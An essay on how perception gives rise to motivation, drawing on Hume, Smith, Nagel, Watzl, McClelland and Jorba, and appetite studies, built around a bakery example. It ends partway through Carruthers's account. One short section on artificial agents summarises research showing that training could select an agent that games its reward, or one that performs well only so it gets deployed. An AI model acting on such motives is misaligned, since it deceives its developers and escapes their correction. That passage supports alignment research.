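# The bridge problem: how perception becomes motivation in animals, people and artificial agents

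## What has to happen between perceiving something and wanting it?

Motivation starts an agent's action and keeps it on course. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, a rat or a piece of software. Perception supplies the information, but information about how things are does not by itself favour doing one thing over another. The bridge problem is the question of what turns a perception into a state that pushes the agent to act on it. The term is not standard. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have arrived at the question separately and have mostly given it their own names.

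Suppose two people walk past a bakery and smell fresh bread. One has not eaten since the previous evening, and the other has just finished a large lunch. Both recognize the smell, but only the hungry person goes in.

### From the smell to the first step

The episode starts with a percept, the information that an agent's senses and their processing deliver at a given moment about its surroundings or body. For example, the agent might perceive fresh bread somewhere to its left. An evaluation follows, in which the thing registers as good or bad for the agent at that moment. The result has a valence, a position on a scale from negative through neutral to positive. The feeling need not be intense, and the psychologist Amitai Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, includes feelings as slight as being moderately pleased with one's lunch.

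A motivational state follows evaluation. This is an internal state that makes some actions more likely or more vigorous before any of them begins. The hungry person is now readier to turn left than to carry on, but hasn't yet turned. The person then chooses between this pull and others, such as the need to catch a train, and carries out the choice by moving.

People can stop partway through this sequence. The full person may find the smell pleasant but not want the food. Somebody on a diet may want the food but decide not to eat it, and somebody who decides to go in may find the door locked.

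The disputed step is from percept to motivational state. Theorists usually propose that evaluation links the two, but they disagree about whether it is a separate event, a part of perceiving, or the motivational state under another name. The later steps are better understood. According to Shenhav, researchers know more about how people coordinate thought and action once they have a goal than about what selects the goal.

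### What hunger changes

Experiments on appetite come fairly close to the bakery example. In *Food Odours Direct Specific Appetite*, participants rated their general appetite on a 100-millimetre line, averaging 62 when hungry and 21 when full. Smells had a much smaller effect, raising appetite from 36 at baseline to between 42 and 47 after participants smelled chocolate, beef, melon or cucumber.

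*On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* (Shanahan and Kahnt, 2022) reviews decades of work on how the body's state affects the perception of smells. In an early experiment, Michel Cabanac had fasting participants rate the scent of orange syrup repeatedly over an hour, and they kept finding it pleasant. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings dropped steeply over a similar period. Cabanac later got the same drop by putting glucose directly into the stomach through a tube, so the effect did not depend on tasting it. Eating a meal lowered people's ratings of cheese and fish smells, but not of lavender.

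A food's appeal depends on recent exposure to that particular food as well as on the body's overall supply of energy. In another experiment, people ate as much as they liked of either bananas or chicken, and afterwards only the smell of the food they had eaten had lost some of its appeal. Chewing the food without swallowing it had a similar but smaller effect, and so did smelling it for five minutes. The full person outside the bakery might therefore ignore the bread because lunch was mostly bread, and still stop for the smell of coffee next door.

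It is also unclear whether hunger affects only the evaluation of a smell or the pull as well. Pleasantness ratings suggest that it affects evaluation. But *Dysfunction of the Mesolimbic Circuit to Food Odors in Women With Anorexia and Bulimia Nervosa*, a brain-imaging study that also included healthy women, found that participants had a stronger desire for the foods they smelled when they were hungry than when they were full, and reported no such effect on how much they liked the smells. Many of the participants had eating disorders, so the result is a weak guide to people in general, but it is a reason not to assume from the outset that "registers as good" and "pulls" are the same thing.

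The two passers-by may not have the same percept. In *Olfactory perceptual decision-making is biased by motivational state*, Shanahan, Bhutani and Kahnt (2021) asked 30 people who had fasted for at least six hours to smell mixtures of cinnamon bun and cedar, or pizza and pine, and say which smell was dominant. The participants then ate cinnamon buns or pizza until they were very full and did the task again. After the meal, a mixture had to contain more of the food smell before they called that smell dominant, but only if it was the smell of the food they had just eaten. Activity in brain areas that process smell shifted in the same direction.

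The effect is modest. The difference between the matching and non-matching mixtures was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.03), and this sort of task cannot fully separate a change in the smell from a change in people's readiness to name it. Still, "the same percept" is an idealisation. The passers-by certainly share a stimulus, and both recognise it as bread. Even if it smells more like bread to the hungry one, that would not explain why a more bread-like smell should make anyone walk towards it.

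### Drive, desire, reward and value

"Wanting bread" can describe a drive or a desire. A drive, such as hunger, is a motivational state that grows as some bodily variable moves away from its setpoint, the level at which the body tends to hold it. A desire is a motivational state directed at an object or outcome, such as this loaf or having something to eat before the meeting. Drives and desires often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Stephen Butterfill's *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* uses the example of chemotherapy, which a patient may pursue because of what they have learned, though no bodily drive favours it.

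Philosophers disagree about what more a desire is than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make some, or feel an urge to if she cannot. The thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back, and tea seems to her like a good idea. Most theories define desire by one of these effects and treat the others as by-products. The most widely held view is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. Rival theories identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in the thing, with its appearing good, with the way it holds attention, or with a kind of learning that underlies all of these. If desire is a disposition to act, we still have to explain how the smell in the bakery case produced or released that disposition. But if desiring the bread consists in its appearing good, perceiving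 and wanting may be much closer together than the list of stages suggests.

Two further terms come from the study of learning. Reward is the signal that evolution or a designer has set up a learning system to obtain more of. Value is the reward that the system can expect from its present situation onwards, usually with later reward counting for less. If every step of delay takes off a tenth, a reward of 10 that lies two steps away contributes 8.1 to the value of where the agent is now. Standing in the bakery doorway feeds nobody, so it brings little reward, but for a hungry person with money it has a high value. (Philosophers also write about perceiving value, and there the word has its everyday sense of goodness.)

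These terms make the problem easier to state exactly, but they do not solve it, because assigning a reward to eating bread already assumes that eating bread matters to this agent at this moment. Shenhav adds that how rewarding an outcome is depends partly on the goals a person already has, so reward alone cannot explain where goals come from.

### Three tests for an answer

Philosophers generally take motivational states to be those that can initiate, guide and control action. *A predictive processing theory of motivation* argues that few theories explain how such states do this, and proposes minimal criteria for a theory that would. We can draw three similar tests from the bakery example.

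An answer must explain why the same percept motivates one agent and not another, or motivates an agent at noon but not at two. Hunger is only part of the explanation, because some process must also connect that bodily state to the bread in the street, so that an empty stomach makes the bread more attractive but not the hardware shop next door. The banana experiment makes this harder to explain, since the change in motivation can be specific to one food.

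An answer must also explain how an agent comes to want something it has never wanted before. People want the smell of a particular bakery, a train ticket, or news of an old friend, and they want some of these before ever getting them. Evolution could have built in a response to sweetness, but not to any of these. A list of inborn triggers is therefore not enough without an account of how new things get onto the list.

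Finally, the state that an answer names must do more than relabel the behaviour. "She went in because she had a motive to go into bakeries" explains nothing. Philosophers have had the same problem defining desire. If a desire is only a disposition to act so as to bring something about, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a woman who tends to stutter has a desire to stutter. The usual fix is to say that a desire disposes an agent to do whatever the agent *believes* will bring the thing about. This is better because it predicts behaviour nobody has yet seen. For example, if the front door is locked, a person who desires the bread will try the side door. But Dennis Stampe found a counterexample. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault may become disposed to serve that way without desiring to double fault.

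A state passes this test more convincingly if researchers can measure or change it independently of the action it is supposed to explain. For example, an experimenter can change the state of people's bodies by giving them glucose through a stomach tube, then see whether their ratings of a smell change.

The tests conflict to some extent. A reflex is easy to specify without relabelling anything, but it handles novelty badly. Because an all-purpose notion of desire handles any novelty, it can become just a label for whatever the agent did.

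### One question under several names

Butterfill asks how bodily states such as hunger line up with learned preferences when the two can diverge, and calls this an interface problem. Steven Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, asks how a drive fixed by the genes can respond to concepts that the brain had to learn from scratch. He calls this a symbol grounding problem for inborn drives, after Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which asked how symbols get their meaning. Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, reports a talk in which Shenhav described the goal problem, which is that no account explains how people come to have one goal and not another. Murayama and Jach, in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (2024), call it a black-box problem when psychologists cite a motive as the cause of behaviour without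 saying what the motive is or how it produces anything. These problems differ somewhat, because Butterfill and Byrnes assume that drives exist and ask what connects them to the rest of the mind, while Shenhav, Murayama and Jach doubt that goals or motives, as usually understood, initiate behaviour.

### Why the question matters for artificial agents

According to Hadi's report, Shenhav explains that researchers could put off the goal problem for so long because the experimenter supplies both the goal and the reward in a laboratory task. Training an AI system looks similar, since the designer chooses the system's inputs and training signal and can record everything it does. But the designer may still not know what the system will come to pursue.

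Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, show why with an agent that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model. Training strengthens whatever inside the agent led to high reward, and several different motivations could have led to it. An agent that wants reward for its own sake would score well. So would an agent that wants something unrelated in the distant future, such as paperclips, if it saw that good results now would lead its developers to deploy it. A collection of narrow motives could also score well if together they covered the situations that came up in training. The agent the designer intended, such as one that follows instructions, may score worse than these if breaking an instruction sometimes earns more reward.

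The difference shows when the agent meets situations unlike those in training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that near-identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes, depending on what motivated the behaviour.

Mallen and Shlegeris say an agent is motivated to seek something if it favours actions that it believes will lead to that thing. They offer this definition as a way to predict output from input, and don't claim that the network contains any part that corresponds to a motive. Their definition partly passes the test about relabelling, because it yields predictions about new situations, but it doesn't explain the middle step.

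Byrnes approaches the question from the opposite direction, starting with the brain. Someone may one day build an AI that learns roughly the way a brain does, and would want it to care about people's welfare for its own sake. People sometimes care about each other in that way, and Byrnes thinks a good first step would be to find out how they come to do so.

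## Can perception move an agent that has no desire to begin with?

The Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, holds that perception cannot move an agent that has no desires. Perception gives people beliefs, but a belief leads to action only in someone who also has a desire that the action would serve. A hungry passer-by who sees that a bakery has bread goes in because they already wanted to eat. Some critics reply that beliefs can move people on their own. Others argue that certain perceptions, such as itches, are motivating in themselves.

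### Hume's two arguments

Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where a passion is roughly what philosophers now call a desire. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) reconstructs two arguments for this claim.

The first argument starts from the claim that people reason only about how ideas relate, as in arithmetic, or about what causes what. Arithmetic alone does not motivate anyone. A person can learn by causal reasoning that walking through the door leads to bread, but this only directs an impulse that has to come from somewhere else. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks there is a third kind of reasoning, practical reasoning, that ends in a motive.

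Hume's other argument is better. Reasoning works by finding out what is true or false. A belief represents the world, so it can be true or false, but a passion represents nothing and can be neither, so reasoning can't produce or remove it. Some philosophers reject this because they think a desire is a perception of something's value. Sinhababu objects that this view doesn't fit mixed feelings. Someone may want to have dinner with a partner's parents in order to meet them, and also want not to because of nerves, and thinking it over need not remove either desire. It would be much harder to keep believing both that it is good to go and that it isn't. Still, Hume's argument doesn't rule out that reasoning might change states that are neither true nor false.

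### From wanting bread to opening the door

Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in the 1960s. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, quotes his principle that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action has that property. For example, someone who wants to turn on the light flips a switch, believing that doing so is turning on the light. Davidson held that the attitude and belief together cause the action as well as justify it.

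Thomas Nagel found this incomplete. Thirst might make someone drink, but it is puzzling that thirst should make anyone put a coin in a slot. Adding a belief about vending machines doesn't explain how the thirst and the belief combine. Christine Korsgaard took the objection further by imagining a being that can work out the means to its ends but has no motivation to take them. If humans differ from this being only in how their minds happen to work, then we pursue the means to our ends only by luck. Yet people seem able to pursue them because they recognise that doing so is rational.

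Finlay thinks Davidson cannot answer this, because Davidson's principle covers only desires to perform actions. People also want things to be the case, such as a baseball team winning, and the means to those ends are separate from the ends. Finlay's own solution is that to desire an end is already to have some motivation to bring it about, including motivation towards whatever one believes to be the means. Someone who believed that the door led to bread, but had no motivation at all to go to the door, would not really want the bread.

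This account plausibly explains how wanting bread becomes wanting to open a door. But it takes the desire for bread as given, so it does not solve the bridge problem.

### Direction of fit

The usual argument that a perception can't play the role of a desire relies on direction of fit, which concerns whether a state of mind or the world should change when the two disagree. Nanay (2013), in *Between Perception and Action*, retells Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the notes may contain the same words, but if the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, whereas if the notes don't match, the detective should correct the notes. Beliefs and perceptions are like the notes, and desires are like the list.

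Michael Smith built an argument on this distinction in 1987. It has three premises:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason, a state of mind that explains why they act, has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world should change to match.
3. To be in such a state is to have a desire.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. Smith also explained the metaphor of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do. Seeing empty shelves tends to end a customer's belief that the shop has bread, but the desire for bread tends to remain, and the customer goes to look elsewhere.

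The third premise is the easiest to accept, but it may weaken the argument the most. If "desire" covers any state that the world should change to match, then a sense of duty, an intention and a craving all count, and we learn little from the conclusion about what moves people. Someone could also object that a single state might have both directions of fit, making it both a belief and a desire, which philosophers call a "besire". *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) questions the broader assumption that desires are necessary for motivation because they have some special feature, such as their direction of fit, that beliefs must lack. Predictive processing theorists go further and try to explain action with prediction-like states alone.

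The argument also concerns only the moment of action. Smith thought that people can reason their way to a new desire by coming to believe that they would have it if they were fully rational. An agent could therefore start with no relevant desire and gain one by learning something, and Smith's three premises would still hold.

### Can a smell strengthen a desire that is already there?

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, rules this out by adding a second claim to the theory, that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from another desire. Sinhababu intends this as a fact about human beings, and other minds could work differently. Sinhababu's dissertation imagines Angels who start life without desires and acquire a motivation whenever they conclude that some future act would be right.

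Sinhababu lists other effects of desire, so that "desire" doesn't just mean "whatever caused the action". Desires direct attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the hum of the refrigerator. They also cause pleasure when the desired outcome looks more likely, and displeasure when it looks less likely. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) says the pleasure is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire multiplied by the rise in probability. If the chance of getting bread goes from 20 to 60 per cent, a hungry person should be about twice as pleased as if it had gone from 20 to 40.

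Vividness matters most in the bakery example. When people see, smell or clearly imagine something they associate with what they want, the desire has a much greater effect on their feelings and a substantially greater effect on their motivation. The smell of bread can therefore strengthen a desire that hunger has already produced, without creating a new one, and a person who has no such desire walks on.

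Hume's own example is Themistocles' secret plan to burn the fleets of the other Greek states. The Athenians heard only that the plan would be very advantageous and very unjust, and they rejected it unanimously. Hume thought this showed less about their love of justice than about the word "advantage", which is too general to picture. If they had imagined burning ships and raiding coasts, they might well have voted for it. The story illustrates his point but is weak evidence for it, because the Athenians never voted on a vivid description of the plan.

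The claim is also hard to refute because it covers only the immediate effect of a vivid image. If seeing a strange fruit makes you want it, and you then see someone fall ill after eating it, your motivation drops, but Sinhababu can say that a new belief has outweighed the original boost. *Le rappresentazioni vivide e i loro effetti*, a commentary sympathetic to the project, asks what vividness is. A review of Sinhababu's book *Humean Nature* objects to the link to pleasure, because people can greatly enjoy fantasies that they would refuse to make real even if they were paid well.

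Stephen Darwall tests the view with the case of Roberta, who learns about other people's suffering, is dismayed, and forms a desire to help. Darwall thinks that her beliefs alone produced the desire. Sinhababu replies that her dismay is a sign of an aversion to suffering that she already had, since beliefs alone don't hurt. This is a reasonable inference, but the dismay shows only that she had the aversion by then, and it could have begun when she heard the news. To know whether she had it earlier, we would need some sign of it from before she heard the news, and Sinhababu acknowledged in 2008 that psychologists had collected very little rigorous data on questions like this.

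### Motives without a prior desire

Nagel accepted that whenever people act on purpose, we can truthfully say they wanted something. But he distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deliberating. Suppose the passer-by, who is full, smells the bread, remembers that there will be nothing for breakfast, and buys a loaf. They certainly want not to go hungry tomorrow. But for Nagel, that may be true only because the thought of tomorrow moved them to act. The desire is then a logical consequence of the motivation and need not be one of its causes. As Adrian Piper describes the view in *Nagel's Internalism*, once we know why somebody wanted to do something, we already know why they did it, and mentioning the desire adds nothing to the explanation.

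Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* objects that this proves much less than Nagel's admirers suppose. Nagel shows that we cannot infer from "she must have wanted it" that a desire caused her to do it, but he doesn't show that no desire caused it. For example, it follows from the meaning of "sunburn" that the sun was responsible, and the sun really did burn the skin. In the breakfast case, a Humean can say that the buyer already had a lasting aversion to hunger and the smell only brought it to mind, and Nagel's argument doesn't settle whether that is true.

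John McDowell drew a stronger conclusion. On his view, a person's conception of the facts can be enough to show why an action looked worth doing, and the desire we attribute to them afterwards adds nothing to the explanation. A virtuous person sees a situation as requiring a certain action, and nobody can fully share that way of seeing it without also seeing a reason to act. Suppose one adult stops to buy a roll for a child at a bakery window who has plainly not eaten, and another walks past. A Humean can say that both may have seen the same thing and cared differently, whereas McDowell would say that the second adult did not see the situation as the first did.

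This would give perception a real role in moving people, and it is partly right, since kind people often notice things that others miss. But "failing to see" could easily become just another label for walking past. If we say that everyone who walks past failed to see, no case could count against the view. It needs evidence of a difference in perception that doesn't depend on who bought the roll, such as what each adult noticed or could later describe. Pigden also finds that McDowell's 1978 paper endorses Nagel's argument that beliefs can motivate unaided, but gives no separate argument for it.

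### Motives that look backward

Smith's first premise links every motive to a goal. Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, denies that link. For example, someone who has just got a raise feels expansive and scatters dollar bills in the street. The person means to scatter the bills, so the action has a purpose, but they are moved by the feeling the raise caused, not by that purpose. Piper calls this a backward-looking motive because it responds to something that has already happened and isn't a desire for any result.

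Honking in a traffic jam and peeling the label off a damp bottle of ginger beer are more ordinary examples of acting without a desire. Piper's evidence is that a person who wanted the label off should be at least a little frustrated when interrupted, but often there is no frustration or regret. In some cases there is no feeling behind the action either, as when a phone rings and you pick it up and say hello. Piper thinks the perception alone can cause this if the response is deeply enough ingrained. A regular customer who turns in at the bakery every morning might be responding in the same way, with no particular wish for bread that day.

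Humeans usually respond by arguing that the feeling includes a desire. Sabine Döring raised the similar case of someone who kicks a table in anger, and Sinhababu suggests that anger includes a desire to act violently, which kicking a table satisfies directly. Piper objects in *The Problem of Moral Motivation* that the Humean model sets no limit on what can count as a desire, so Humeans can always respond this way.

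That objection is fair against the most minimal versions of the theory, but less fair against Sinhababu's, which predicts that desires affect pleasure and attention as well as action. His theory has a problem if people feel no interest or disappointment when they peel labels, but neither side has measured what people feel. Few people would have learned to answer phones if they had never wanted to speak to anyone. The telephone example may therefore show that a perception can prompt action without a current desire, but not that it could have done so from the start.

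### Cake on the counter

Some philosophers think motivation can be part of the perception itself. Watzl (2014), in *Perceptual Guidance*, describes a piece of chocolate cake on the kitchen counter. You aren't hungry, and you ate too much of it last night, but it looks appealing each time you see it. Likewise, an explosion outside the window pulls your attention away from work you want to finish, and a band in the square makes your foot start tapping. Watzl argues for the perceptual guidance claim, which says that in cases like these a conscious perceptual experience motivates the person without help from any other motivational state.

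The claim that perception can move an agent that has no desire to begin with is stronger than the claim that we perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers. You can see that cake is edible without feeling drawn to eat it.

Watzl argues that it is simpler to treat a cake's attraction as part of how the cake looks than as a separate urge. In Watzl's example, a cake looks delicious but feels repellently soft when you touch it with a fork. You know at once that the attraction is visual and the repulsion tactile. If these were separate urges, you would have to know what had caused each one, and people are often wrong about such causes. They may have no idea which feature of a cake makes it look good.

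I find this fairly convincing about where the pull is.

The cake example does not settle where the attraction came from. A desire for sweet things could make cake look appealing, and the attraction would then be part of the experience but still depend on the desire. People who aren't hungry may still have desires, since someone who is full of one food can still have an appetite for another. Watzl also leaves open how one experience could have both directions of fit if direction of fit separates perceptions from desires, and why most experiences seem to have only one.

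Nanay avoids this problem by giving perception a smaller role. To pick up a cup, you have to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly what it weighs. Nanay calls the states that do this pragmatic representations and argues that they are perceptual, though usually unconscious. In one demonstration, people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. They miss at first, then adapt. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. As they relearn it, they see the basket in the same place and their beliefs about it stay the same, so something else must be changing to correct their aim. Nanay thinks the best candidate is an unconscious perceptual state.

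A pragmatic representation would guide the hungry person's hand to the loaf, but it would do the same for a baker stacking the shelves. Nanay accepts this. He distinguishes the part of an action's mental cause that represents the world from the part that "moves us to act", and leaves the second part aside.

### What makes an itch different

Itches, pains and things that grab our attention are the best candidates for perceptions that move us directly. The philosophers Tom McClelland and Marta Jorba propose three conditions that any explanation of these perceptions should meet.

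An itch has direct motivational force, making you want to scratch even if you believe that scratching will make it worse. It may also make you want to apply an ointment, but that motivation disappears if you find out that you are allergic to the ointment. The itch's force is also non-obligatory, since you can leave an itch alone. Finally, an itch has intention-independent influence. It can lead you to scratch without intending to, as when you stop concentrating and find your hand already scratching.

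McClelland and Jorba argue that none of the five main accounts meets all three.

| Account | Where the push comes from | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The itch represents how things are, for example that there is an unpleasant sensation on your arm | This moves you only if you also want to end the sensation and believe that scratching will help |
| Conative | The itch triggers a desire to scratch | The push comes from the desire and not from the itch itself |
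| Reflexive | The itch triggers a reflex | You can decide not to scratch |
| Imperativist | The itch has a command as its content: scratch here | Obeying a command takes an intention, and people scratch absent-mindedly |
| Dual content | The itch both describes and commands | The command part has the same problem |

In McClelland and Jorba's affordance model, an itch is the perception of an opportunity to scratch, and it automatically starts the process of scratching. The early stages of an action happen in the brain before any muscle moves, and the brain can stop them there. Seeing a teapot, for example, activates some of the processes involved in grasping it. McClelland and Jorba call this an automatic motor initiation. You cannot prevent this initiation when you itch, but you can usually stop yourself from scratching. They compare the feeling to standing in a crowd that is pushing forward,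 where you will move unless you resist.

The model fits the three conditions well, and it explains why a severe pain can overwhelm us when a mild one does not. The evidence is less complete. Experiments with teapots show that perception can prepare a movement, but not that we feel this preparation as an urge. Preparation can also depend on what a person is trying to do. Cups may prompt someone clearing a dinner table to grasp them, but cups in a museum don't prompt visitors to do so. McClelland and Jorba respond that itches don't depend on goals like this.

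The case against the conative account is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on introspection about an imaginary person. In this person, every itch automatically triggers two desires, one to scratch and one to apply ointment. The argument is that the itch would still seem to push towards scratching in a special way, so the push cannot come from the desires. But even if the conative account is right, an itch would produce a desire to scratch in somebody who had no such desire a moment earlier, so perception would still have started the motivation.

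### Back at the bakery

An itch prompts one specific movement, whereas the hungry person has several ways of getting bread and will drop any of them on learning that it won't work. A desire and a belief explain this sort of flexible behaviour well. McClelland and Jorba agree that eating a cake ordinarily depends on a desire for cake and not just on seeing it. Their model is more useful for explaining what happens just before, when the smell makes both passers-by turn their heads.

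The Humean theory therefore identifies the states that jointly cause the hungry person to go in, and it explains why the full person, who has the same belief about the bread, walks on. But it explains very little about how the hungry person's desire arose. Hunger is an unmotivated desire in Nagel's sense, meaning that deliberation did not produce it. Even Sinhababu's stronger version of the theory rules out only beliefs creating desires *through reasoning*. Neither an empty stomach nor a smell is a premise in reasoning, so the smell of coffee could give the full person a completely new desire for coffee without violating any Humean principle.

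A Humean might say that the person had a dormant desire for coffee and that the smell strengthened it. We can't use the appetite ratings from the smell experiments to decide which account is right, because the participants already reported some appetite before they smelled anything. The Humean would also have to explain where the dormant desire came from, since no infant has one.

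## Is a desire itself a way of perceiving value?

Some philosophers think a desire already has something perceptual or evaluative in it. If so, we miscount when the full person outside the bakery smells coffee and suddenly wants some, and we naturally count two states, a perception of coffee and a desire for it, and ask how one led to the other. On this view, there is much less to explain between perception and motivation.

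The idea that desiring something means evaluating it positively goes back at least to Aristotle, and some philosophers have recently defended it again. But Lauria and Deonna (2017) write in *The Nature of Desire* that most philosophers since Hume have largely taken for granted the more popular view that desires are dispositions to act.

### Wanting as seeming good

Dennis Stampe argued in 1987 that wanting is a kind of perception, so that to want coffee is for coffee to seem good to you. Graham Oddie defends a similar view in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book. On this view, an agent perceives or thinks about a prospect, and to desire it is for it to appear good in some way. A prospect can appear good without being believed good. A cigarette can look good to someone who sincerely believes that smoking it would be bad, just as a stick half under water looks bent to people who know it is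 straight.

Stampe and Oddie say that such an appearance moves people by giving them a reason. Seeing a cup gives you some reason to believe there is a cup, and when a drink looks good, that gives you some reason to get it. Oddie illustrates this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman. In Oddie's version, a chip that a demon put in Radioman's brain makes him turn on every radio within reach. He dislikes the noise, gets nothing out of turning the dial, and can't stop. Radiowoman behaves the same way, but the prospect of a playing radio attracts her, and she is satisfied when it comes on. Oddie thinks that only Radiowoman wants the radios on, and that only her behaviour makes sense from the inside. If she found out that the demon had planted her desire too, she would have to treat it as an illusion, and it would stop giving her a reason.

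Like the nervous tennis player, Radioman is good evidence that a push to act isn't enough for a desire. But comparing him with Radiowoman doesn't explain where the push comes from. Radioman has it without any appearance of good, and it seems possible to have the appearance without the push, since people can evaluate something positively and still not be motivated to bring it about. Oddie explains why it is reasonable for Radiowoman to act, but not how the appearance of good moves her to do so.

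Animals and small children are another difficulty. Rats want to get away from cats but do not seem to have a concept of goodness (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, makes a similar point about a young child who wants the ice cream at a restaurant. Her desire makes her choice as reasonable as an adult's would be, though she can't yet think about reasons. Shaw responds by dropping the requirement that a desire have goodness or reasons in its content. On Shaw's view, basic desires such as appetites have the biological function of attuning us to our reasons, and they can perform it without the creature knowing.

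### Desires that outlast the evidence

Alex Gregory thinks a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. His best evidence is how easily some desires disappear. You want a coffee, but you lose the desire when you remember that it would be your third before noon and would make you feel sick. Visual illusions, by contrast, persist after you learn the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after you measure them.

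Other desires persist even after a person concludes that there is no reason to act on them. Shaw imagines Tom, who wants a slice of dry cake only because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters Tom so that chocolate will hurt him and give him no pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and concludes that the coating now counts against eating the cake, but when he looks at the cake, he still feels inclined to eat it. A rational person in Tom's position would give up the belief that he had a reason to eat the cake, so the inclination that remains can't be that belief.

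A theory therefore has to explain why evidence removes some desires and not others. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) does this by proposing that a desire is produced in two stages. First, beliefs, perceptions and imagination supply a neutral description of the prospect, for example that the coffee is hot, tastes a certain way and contains caffeine. A separate capacity for telling good from bad then produces the desire from that description. Evidence can affect the first stage. If you remember that you have just brushed your teeth, you imagine coffee mixed with mint, and it no longer seems good. Ordinary perception may work similarly. Someone who learns that a species of eucalypt has round leaves when young and long leaves when mature may start seeing one kind of tree in a forest where they used to see two.

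Evidence can also fail to change a desire. A coffee drinker may be so used to imagining the usual taste that they leave out the new fact about the mint, or may imagine mint and coffee together without the second stage registering how bad the combination would be. McCormack suggests that bodily pleasures trigger this stage especially easily and so produce more false positives, which would explain why appetites are harder to change by argument than most other desires.

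This explains Tom's case quite well, because the chocolate can still look good to him after he stops believing it is good. The weakness is that the two stages could explain any result. If a desire fades, we can say that the description changed, and if it persists, we can say that something misfired. The account would be more convincing if it predicted which desires would fade. It seems to imply, for instance, that getting Tom to picture the pain in detail should weaken his desire more than merely telling him about it, and an experiment could test this.

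A harder case is a desire that persists when its object no longer seems good and the person no longer believes it is. Richard Holton and Kent Berridge describe addicts who crave a drug and may see nothing good in it. Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, notes that one could reply that such a craving is not a proper desire, because the addict could not offer it as a reason for taking the drug. That puts the addict in the same category as Radioman. This reply preserves the definition, but the sight of a syringe still makes the addict cross the room, so perception can evidently lead to motivation without anything looking good.

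### Emotions and hunger

Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, makes a similar proposal about emotions to explain how someone can act for a reason. Suppose a man realises that he ought not to mistreat his wife, and stops. A Humean explains this with a desire, but if the desire is only an urge, like an urge to own a saucer of mud, it doesn't justify anything. A Kantian explains it with the man's judgement, which does justify stopping, but Döring doubts that a judgement can move anyone by itself. She argues that emotions can both justify and motivate because they are affective perceptions. An emotion represents a situation as being a certain way, much as seeing does, so it can justify a judgement without inference. It is also a feeling with motivational force, so a person who sees the situation rightly is already motivated to act.

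A Humean could reply that the man feels something only because he already cared about his wife, just as Sinhababu took Roberta's dismay to reveal an existing aversion to suffering. Döring argues that if this prior desire includes an evaluation, the Humean has given up the original theory, and if it doesn't, it can't make the man's action reasonable. This is a good point about justification, but it leaves open whether the emotion created the motivation or drew on existing motivation. The account also doesn't carry over easily from emotions to desires in general. Döring later co-wrote a chapter subtitled "Why We Need Not Value What We Want" for Lauria and Deonna's book.

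Hunger may be a perceptual state that evaluates nothing. Matthen argues that it is simply a desire to eat, which a dedicated sense produces directly. Many things affect this sense, including the time of day, the smell of good food, company, and even the belief, true or false, that the last meal was smaller than usual. On this view, people don't first sense that their body is short of energy and then want to eat because of a general wish to stay healthy.

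Matthen draws evidence from both how hunger feels and how it works. A hungry dog eats without knowing that food will restore its energy, or even that eating will make it less hungry. Hunger also doesn't correspond to any single fact. Food takes so long to digest that an animal that ate until its energy stores had recovered would go on eating for hours. Animals therefore have to get hungry in anticipation, at regular times and when good food is around, and these occasions have little in common except that they are good times to eat. Sight has to provide facts because we use them for so many purposes. Knowing the layout of your living room helps you to cross it in the dark, redecorate it and describe it to a friend. Appetite has only one use, so it can motivate eating directly, without representing a fact.

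Hunger isn't a reflex, though. Someone engrossed in a difficult paper may not eat because they don't notice they're hungry, and an examiner due at an oral exam will notice their hunger but wait to eat.

For hunger, then, there may be no gap between sensing and wanting. Patrick Butlin objects that hunger isn't a desire at all, because animal experiments suggest that it works less directly, by changing how rewarding food is. Matthen replies that the dispute depends on what it means to derive one desire from another, and that only reasoning can do this. That answers the view that hunger derives from a more general desire for a stable body, but it does little to answer Butlin's experimental argument. Matthen also accepts that hunger settles only when and how much to eat, while a separate system of pleasure and disgust settles what to eat, so the hungry passer-by's desire to eat doesn't yet single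 out the bread.

### Pleasure built into an imagined roll

The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes pleasure the central ingredient of desire. The account in Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, draws on research into how people make decisions by imagining what would happen. Applied to the bakery, it has four steps:

1. The passer-by imagines going in and eating a roll.
2. Valuation networks in the brain take this imagined outcome and its immediate consequences as input, and respond with some amount of pleasure or displeasure.
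3. The brain binds that response into the representation of eating the roll, which thereby becomes a representation of a pleasant future event. This is the desire.
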